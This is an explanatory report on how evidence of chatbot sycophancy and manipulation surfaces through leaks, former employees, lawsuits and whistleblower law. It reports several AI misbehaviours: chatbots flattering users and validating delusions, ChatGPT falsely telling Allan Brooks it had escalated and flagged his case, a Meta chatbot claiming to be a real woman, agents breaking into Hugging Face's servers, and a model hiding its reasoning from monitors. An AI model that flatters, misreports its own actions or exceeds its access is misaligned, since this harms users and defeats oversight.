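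Harm from chatbot manipulation would be harder to find by asking users than harm from Instagram. Teenagers on Instagram knew that they felt bad, and some told researchers that they felt addicted and could not stop. A man whose chatbot has persuaded him that his wife is unreasonable may say it helped him a lot, and a survey like Instagram's would then record him as better off. Psychologists had also studied body image and social comparison long before Instagram existed, whereas OpenAI warned that its estimates of emotional reliance could change as it revised its definitions.

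Chatbots also change faster than Facebook's feed did. Facebook introduced MSI in 2018 and was still defending it to investors three years later, so its researchers had time to study the effects. HH lasted about four days. A May 2025 survey about the past 30 days would have mixed people's experiences of HH with their experiences of the versions before and after it. An employee would have to match each conversation to the version that produced it, which requires the company's logs.

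Haugen's legal argument also depended on Facebook having public shareholders. Google and Meta have them too, so staff who work on their chatbots could make the same kind of complaint. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it released HH. Securities law also forbids deceiving private investors, but they receive fewer public statements that an employee could compare with internal records. Those investors might also welcome a chatbot that people return to every day. Other whistleblower laws might protect the employee, but only if they covered a report about flattery.

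## How inside information about chatbots has reached the public

No employee of an AI developer is publicly known to have released records about a chatbot on the scale of Haugen's. Inside information has instead come from anonymous interviews, named former employees, a leaked rulebook and lawsuits. Some of it is much easier to check than the rest.

### Anonymous interviews

A reporter who promises anonymity can reach current employees who would not otherwise talk. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source saw the events or heard about them from a colleague, or whether the source has a grudge. Reporters partly make up for this by finding several people who tell the same story. Hill and Valentino-DeVries relied on four employees for their account of how the GPT-4o version called HH won its A/B test, but on only one member of the Model Behavior team for why it had felt off.

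OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and offers ways to do so anonymously. The policy may encourage staff to speak up internally, but those who talk to reporters still have reason to hide their names.

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) republishes an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer into people who lost touch with reality while using chatbots. One anonymous source belonged to OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, eight specialists who advise the company on users' mental health. The source said the council had opposed an "adult mode", which would let users have pornographic conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had initially decided to release it anyway.

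A second source close to the council confirmed its opposition. In March 2026, a month after the council member spoke to the newspaper, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI said it had delayed the launch to focus on higher priorities. These public events confirm that the plan existed, but not what the council advised or whether its advice influenced OpenAI. Employees and investors had also objected, so the decision can't be attributed to the council alone.

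The same source revealed that council members did not know how OpenAI had estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania. Outsiders already knew that the company had published little about its methods, but not that its own advisers could not check them. The council members also met only staff who already took the problem seriously, and did not know what the rest of the company thought. A council member can therefore describe the limits on what OpenAI's advisers see, but can say little about how the company trains its models. Anonymity gives such a source limited protection, because the council has only eight members.

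The Observer also drew on other outlets' reporting on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Former employees had told The Verge that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged", and the Washington Post had reported that he wanted to make it more provocative to boost its popularity. These reports are evidence of a motive, and outsiders can test whether the chatbot behaves that way. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models with a conversation in which a simulated user became more and more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on.

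Grok did worst, often treating disturbing messages as role-play without checking whether the user meant them. Nicholls's results are consistent with the former employees' account, but could equally reflect carelessness. They also can't explain the breakdown of Jim, a British sign-maker whom the newspaper interviewed, because he used an earlier version of Grok. Doctors detained him in a psychiatric facility in April 2025 and now believe his long conversations with the chatbot caused a psychotic episode.

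Readers can catch some of the newspaper's mistakes. It described a two-week period when GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic, but HH lasted only about four days. They have no similar way to check the council member's account of private meetings.

### Steven Adler and the Brooks transcripts

Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after nearly four years (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). When he announced his departure the following January, he warned that AI companies were racing ahead without solving safety (Fortune, 2025). His best-known evidence about chatbot flattery came from a user.

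That user was Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose formula was supposed to break the internet. He had no history of mental illness. His conversations took place over three weeks in May 2025, after OpenAI had gone back to GG, and ran to more than a million words. Brooks gave Adler permission to study them.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks, after realising that ChatGPT had misled him, told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". It later claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag, that it had raised another flag manually, and that staff would review the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT can neither send a conversation for human review nor see whether an automatic system has flagged it. A more trusting user would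 have believed that his complaint had reached OpenAI.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to report "a deeply troubling experience". After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, the next reply said that chatbots make mistakes and suggested pressing thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but got no better response. Adler sympathised with the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and are often not trained to help someone in crisis. But the exchange shows that a company can fail to learn of manipulation even when a user notices it and complains three times. An employee with access to the support records could have found out how many other people had received the same replies.

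Adler also ran some of the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released to the public. Zeff reported that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. OpenAI therefore already had tools that could recognise this behaviour. The figures come from one extreme conversation, so they can't show how common such conversations were.

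Adler observed much of this directly in the transcripts, the support emails and OpenAI's reply to him. But he had left OpenAI months before Brooks's conversations, so he had no inside knowledge of how the company trained or monitored the version Brooks used. His experience helped him choose the right questions and tools, but another researcher with the same transcripts could repeat his analysis. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study in which Stanford researchers also worked from users' verbatim transcripts.

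Later in October 2025, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or emotional attachment. That week, Adler argued in the New York Times that the company was not doing enough for its users, according to Briefly's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. He wanted OpenAI to publish such figures regularly, since one month's estimate can't show whether things are improving. He had to ask because a former employee who takes no documents usually knows only what the company was doing when he left.

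### Zoë Hitzig on advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times two days later. She is an economist who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026).

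Hitzig did not object to advertising in itself, since it can help pay for expensive models. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". Gizmodo quoted her warning that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. OpenAI had promised to keep the conversations separate from the ads, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that Hitzig expected later ads to break the company's rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presented her distrust of OpenAI as her main point.

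Her economic argument is plausible. Under a flat subscription, a user who sends twice as many messages costs OpenAI more and pays the same. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad, so the company earns more from compulsive users.

Hitzig's account is mostly inference. She knew from her own work how OpenAI thought about prices, but released no documents. When she wrote that the company already tried to maximise daily users, she cited press reports, and she said only that flattery was the likely means. Her prediction about later ads may prove right, but it is not evidence of what the company has done. Users can see whether an ad is labelled, but not whether ad revenue has influenced the choice of reward signals, so evidence of that would have to come from someone still at the company.

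Reuters' *Time for trial and error is over* summarised an essay that David Robinson, another former OpenAI employee, published in The Atlantic in October 2026. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped draft its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches. He complained that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson wrote about safety in general, but the GPT-4o update fits his description, since OpenAI introduced its sycophancy tests only after releasing it.

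### Meta's leaked rules

Some inside information has come from leaked documents, which don't depend on a witness's memory. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved it. Its examples of acceptable behavior included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

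Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. He also called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, but this defence is weak because several departments had approved the document containing them. Under the rules, however, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal ones, so the document is evidence of what Meta tolerated rather than what it wanted. Meta did not release the revised version, so outsiders could check the correction only by testing the chatbots.

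The rules matter here because a child who enjoys a romantic conversation with a chatbot, or a lonely adult who believes the chatbot is a person, is unlikely to report it. Reuters reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. His family shared the chats, and Meta's rules did not forbid chatbots to make such claims. Neither the chats nor the rules showed whether Meta had allowed these claims in order to increase use. Reuters would have needed the staff discussions behind the rules to find that out.

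### Lawsuits

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. This could eventually reveal reward weights, A/B test results and messages between staff. Before then, the plaintiffs have mainly the user's own chats and press reports. The complaint that starts a lawsuit contains accusations that the court has not yet tested.

In a review of legal filings published in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), NPR counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users by the start of September 2026, most of them about ChatGPT. Some of these suits, and a criminal investigation in Florida, are about shootings. The shooting cases provide little evidence about user-pleasing manipulation, even when they show that a company ignored a danger, because a user who asks a chatbot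 for help with planned violence may not have been under its influence.

Other lawsuits directly concern reliance and flattery. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reported on one over the death of Austin Gordon, who killed himself at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a complaint by David Rosenthal, who began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to help write poetry. He alleges that it became his medical adviser, told him he had "every right" to stop a drug his doctor had prescribed, and worsened his illness with "constant praise" until he was admitted to hospital. He already had an ADHD diagnosis and a history of depression and bipolar symptoms, so his chats alone cannot establish how much of his decline ChatGPT caused. OpenAI did not respond to CBS News.

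Rosenthal's complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders, which makes it more credible than a collection of the worst replies. A court could compare the complaint with the full record. GG was the default version during his first weeks of use. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers could ask which version produced each answer and how OpenAI had tested it for sycophancy.

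Adam Raine's parents have alleged that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm while he continued to use ChatGPT. If true, this would show that the company's software had detected warning signs, but not that an employee had read them. OpenAI has argued in court filings that users who came to harm were breaching its terms of service. This has little bearing on whether ChatGPT manipulated anyone, since a user can break the rules and still be misled. OpenAI also said that the Raines' original complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context, which is a good reason to read the complete chats.

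In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit, which also names Altman, alleges that they failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and marketed it as safe, including for children. What OpenAI's managers knew is central to a failure-to-warn claim, so the emails Altman received in March 2025 from users who thought ChatGPT uniquely understood them could become important evidence. They would help show when managers learned of a possible problem, but not that the company intended it.

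Many cases will end before the public learns this much. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, settled suits by several families who alleged harm to children. A settlement can compensate a family sooner and spare them a trial, but the company's records usually stay private. Meta did go to trial over its social networks, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm from addictive design features, the first verdict of its kind. The verdict does not establish that anyone designed a chatbot to be addictive, but it may encourage lawyers to seek the same kinds of internal records from chatbot developers.

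### The routes compared

| Route and main example | Kind of evidence | Delay before disclosure | Risk to the source | Harm, knowledge or motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous interviews: OpenAI staff on GPT-4o | Several people's memories of tests and discussions | About seven months | Dismissal if the company identifies them | Knowledge, and motive from retention goals |
| Anonymous interviews: OpenAI's wellbeing council | Two sources on the council's advice | Weeks to months | Loss of an advisory post; only eight possible members | Knowledge of the council's objections |
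| Named former employee: Adler | A user's transcripts, support emails and OpenAI's reply | About five months | Possible legal or career costs, but no job to lose | Harmful conduct in one case; little about what managers knew |
| Named former employee: Hitzig | Her judgment of the company's incentives | Two days after the ad test began | She had already given up her job | Motive only |
| Leaked document: Meta's chatbot rules | A genuine internal rulebook | Unknown, but the rules were still in use | Dismissal or a lawsuit if Meta finds the source | Knowledge of what the rules allowed; not how often it happened |
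| Lawsuits: OpenAI and Character.AI | Users' chats first, company records later if the case continues | Months for a complaint, often years for records | Loss of privacy for families; staff may have to testify | Alleged harm; knowledge and motive only if records emerge |

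## Nondisparagement agreements, the right-to-warn letter and dismissals

Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig both criticised OpenAI under their own names after leaving it. Someone who left a year before Adler would have taken a much greater financial risk by doing so, because until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign nondisparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company.

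### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments. Employees normally keep vested equity after leaving. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI employees could lose theirs if they refused to sign the company's exit agreement, or if they signed and later broke its terms. The practice appears to go back to 2017.

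Anyone who signed the agreement permanently gave up the right to criticise OpenAI in public. They also promised not to do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Signers therefore could not warn anyone about the terms, and a recruit could earn equity for years and learn of the condition only when leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement when he resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left. The estimate of the equity's value is the less certain figure, since OpenAI's shares had no public price.

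Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. An employee who signed in 2023 gave up the right to publicly criticise later events, such as a 2025 update that made the chatbot flatter users, even if they knew about them only from newspapers.

On 17 May, Vox published the journalist Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo should have kept his equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about those provisions and approved them.

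OpenAI also dropped nondisparagement terms from its standard exit agreement. It released former employees from the old terms, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, over 500 people may have signed, of whom five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The number released is probably much higher, since nobody has to announce it. But Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, noted in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had still not said whether it would stop critics from ever selling their equity, which would make it worth little.

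In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal law by prohibiting staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns. The SEC has not announced any action. An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because few departing employees will risk most of their savings on a lawyer's opinion that a court would strike it down.

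### What employees still may not disclose

Ending the nondisparagement terms did not free former employees to publish what they knew. Kokotajlo still had to keep OpenAI's secrets because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. The table uses Saunders's distinctions between kinds of information.

| Duty | What it covers | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisparagement | Criticism, even if it is true and uses only public information | An opinion that the company's chatbot flatters people |
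| Confidentiality | Anything non-public, including internal discussions | The results of an A/B test, or the fact that colleagues objected to a launch |
| Protection of trade secrets | Technical information that a rival could use to copy the system | The weights on the reward signals |

Companies enforce duties of secrecy. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained trade secrets by hiring Apple's staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reported that in November OpenAI accused Apple of learning about an unreleased device from an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI before returning to Apple. Both companies were trying to protect products from a competitor. Duties of secrecy serve that purpose best, and are harder to defend when they hide the fact that a product harms its users.

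### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there, was the only current employee to sign openly.

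The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. They said employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise their concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated.

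This argument applies well to flattery. An employee who finds a factory dumping chemicals in a river can usually name the law it is breaking, but no statute limits how much a chatbot may flatter its users, so an employee with strong evidence of manipulation might have nothing illegal to report. The signatories listed manipulation among their concerns, along with growing inequality and human extinction. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since protected some reports about AI risks, but mainly reports about the most extreme risks.

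### The principles applied to an A/B test

The signatories of the right-to-warn letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Suppose an analyst at a chatbot developer has the results of an A/B test in which a new version raised the share of users who returned the next day from 50% to 51%. When the company surveyed both groups a month later, people who had used the new version were twice as likely to regret ending a friendship on the chatbot's advice. Few had complained, and the company is about to launch the new version.

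Companies would have to stop banning criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics by interfering with their vested equity. The analyst could then resign and argue in a newspaper that choosing chatbots by how often users return will leave companies with flattering ones. But she could not mention the test, so readers could not tell that she knew more than any other commentator.

Companies would also have to provide a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. This would suit the analyst much better, because she could hand over the full results. Saunders wanted reports to go to all the recipients at once, so that nobody could suppress them. His example of a bad system was a phone line to a single board member who could tell who was calling. Anonymity would still be difficult if only six people had opened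 the file. Saunders also hoped that an independent organisation could warn the public about a company without giving details, but users would not know from such a warning which answers to distrust.

Under the principle of open criticism, employees could raise their concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders's definition of a trade secret covers the reward weights but not the survey results, which would not help anyone build the chatbot. The company might reply that a rival would want to know what raises return visits. American law partly supports this argument, since business information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors lack it. The analyst could leave out the return figures and publish only the regrets, but she would lose her best evidence of why the company wanted to launch.

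Finally, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists, and should never release more than necessary. In Saunders's example, an employee waits 30 days for an answer before talking to a reporter. A 30-day wait would have been too long to stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the employee could still have challenged the version that replaced it.

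It is also unclear who decides that a channel has failed. If the company replies on day 29 that it has examined the results and disagrees with the analyst, managers will think the process worked. Saunders thought companies should not punish an employee who publicly claims otherwise, but he described the principles as a direction for laws and policies, with details still to settle. One such detail is what counts as a risk. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, and that definition plainly includes flattery. But a company could accept all four principles and still apply them only to weapons and cyberattacks.

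### What the companies replied and now promise

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline, opened that April, and a new safety committee. OpenAI did not commit to any of the four principles in its reply. Google did not respond to reporters. In July 2024, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing similar nondisparagement terms from its severance agreements since 1 June. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them.

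OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. According to AIWI, however, the protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees could not enforce, and the policy does not make clear how independent the people handling reports are from the legal department, human resources and executives. AIWI also found that the policy does not rule out using legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of court. An analyst who reported the A/B test and later sued over her dismissal might therefore be unable to obtain the company's conclusions about the test.

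AIWI also reported scores from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. As of January 2026, Anthropic had received 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google had received 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers had received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by then, though Anthropic had promised to publish its own. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company with a good score could still treat a whistleblower badly.

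Employees' trust in these channels is harder to measure. The four anonymous signatories at OpenAI asked for an anonymous reporting process about two months after the company opened its hotline, so they presumably did not think the hotline was enough. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* gives one reason staff might have been wary. After the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, an inquiry examined his conduct, and the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give investigators information. But four people are too few to represent OpenAI's staff, and the company has since rewritten its policy.

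### The case for confidentiality

Saunders accepted that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. AI developers are targets for spies as well as competitors. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that staff had long complained to management that internal information was too widely available. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects.

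If OpenAI fixes this by letting employees see only what they need for their own work, fewer of them will be able to notice manipulation. Under such a rule, Frances Haugen would probably never have seen Facebook's research on teenagers. A company could limit this effect by restricting access to model designs more tightly than access to evaluation results, which are of little use to spies.

User privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy. An employee who leaked users' conversations would harm the people she wanted to protect. Allan Brooks chose to give Adler his transcripts, but users in an A/B test have not agreed to have theirs published. This is a reason to withhold conversations, but not the analyst's results, which are totals for large groups and identify nobody.

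Companies also need employees to speak frankly to each other. Members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team discussed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update on Slack, and they might have been more guarded if they had expected the press to publish their messages. Facebook gave a similar reason for withholding its research from two senators. Disclosure would do some harm, but how much depends mostly on what is disclosed. A regulator could learn that a test had found harm without seeing who had argued with whom about it. On balance, these arguments justify strict secrecy for designs and conversations, and much less secrecy for findings about what a product does to people.

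### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also judge whether it is safe to speak up by what happened to colleagues. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

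Ryan Beiermeister's case is closer to the subject of chatbot manipulation. She was a senior safety executive at OpenAI who opposed the "adult mode" planned for ChatGPT. In February 2026, the week Hitzig published her essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

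Both accounts could be partly right, and outsiders have no documents to judge them by. OpenAI later shelved adult mode, which suggests that her objections were reasonable, and its own wellbeing advisers reportedly shared them. That decision does not show why the company dismissed her. Whatever the true reason, an employee considering whether to oppose a popular feature would have noticed that she was dismissed after objecting to one.

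### Three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

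On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

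OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It has not disclosed specifics, although it told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a 9 October statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

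All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he did as part of his job. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and she said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

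The dispute is especially hard to settle because the messages that might have cleared Korbak or proved the company right were set to disappear. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and many people in his industry use them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but its remaining employees then do not know what to avoid. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors.

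The researchers' published concerns were about monitoring AI reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before answering, and people can read these steps to see what a model is planning. Balesni and others wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he believed OpenAI dismissed him for raising such concerns. The case is evidence about whether employees will dare to speak, not about whether chatbots manipulate people, because none of these concerns involved flattery or emotional dependence.

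The evidence that the dismissals discourage staff from speaking up is worrying but one-sided. In an open letter on 8 October, the three dismissed employees wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted an earlier memo in which OpenAI told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The reports of fear come from people with a grievance, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm them publicly. The inspection of personal phones could also deter staff from reporting manipulation anonymously to a journalist.

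Representative Greg Casar responded to the first report with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers also cited New York Times reporting that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

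The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, may not reassure them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

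## Legal protection in California and the rest of the United States

OpenAI can change its own policy against retaliation. An employee who wants firmer protection needs to make a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. California's law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of law and, since January 2026, some employees who report a catastrophic risk. A report that a chatbot flatters users does not clearly fall into either category.

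### Reporting a suspected violation

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. According to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. A reasonable belief can qualify even if it turns out to be wrong.

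Employees whose job is to find such problems have the same protection as other employees. The section also covers people who refuse to take part in illegal activity and people the employer only suspects of making a report. In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew the facts. This matters at a chatbot developer, where the managers who hear a warning have often seen the same test results.

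In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister for a reason she disputes. This rule would help someone in her position only if her objections to "adult mode" had pointed to a breach of law.

The court may order a losing employer to pay the employee's legal fees. The current text on FindLaw also sets a penalty, paid to the employee, of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

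Section 1102.5 does not restrict what employers do to employees who break the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer might argue that its retention figures or reward weights are trade secrets.

### What SB 53 added

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the act requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

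The act created a class of "covered employee", who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, judged in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that most staff whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, though a court may have to decide. An analyst who runs A/B tests on retention probably does not qualify.

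A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee may also report a violation of SB 53. Either report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's managers or other covered employees who can investigate. Other employees can also report violations of SB 53, but they must rely on section 1102.5 for protection.

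Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these matters internally. The company must tell the reporter each month what it has done, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. An employee can use the channel in good faith but is protected against retaliation only with reasonable cause, so someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could lose their anonymity and then have no claim under the act. LawAI also noted that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies to try to identify an anonymous reporter.

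The act forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making any of these disclosures or any that section 1102.5 protects. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General.

A court can also act before the trial, for example by ordering a company to reinstate a dismissed employee temporarily. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

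SB 53 left the penalty for retaliation at $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large developer breaks its duties to publish, report and speak truthfully, and only the Attorney General can seek it. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, but Luskin (2025) complained in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the act does not specify back pay or damages and still allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration.

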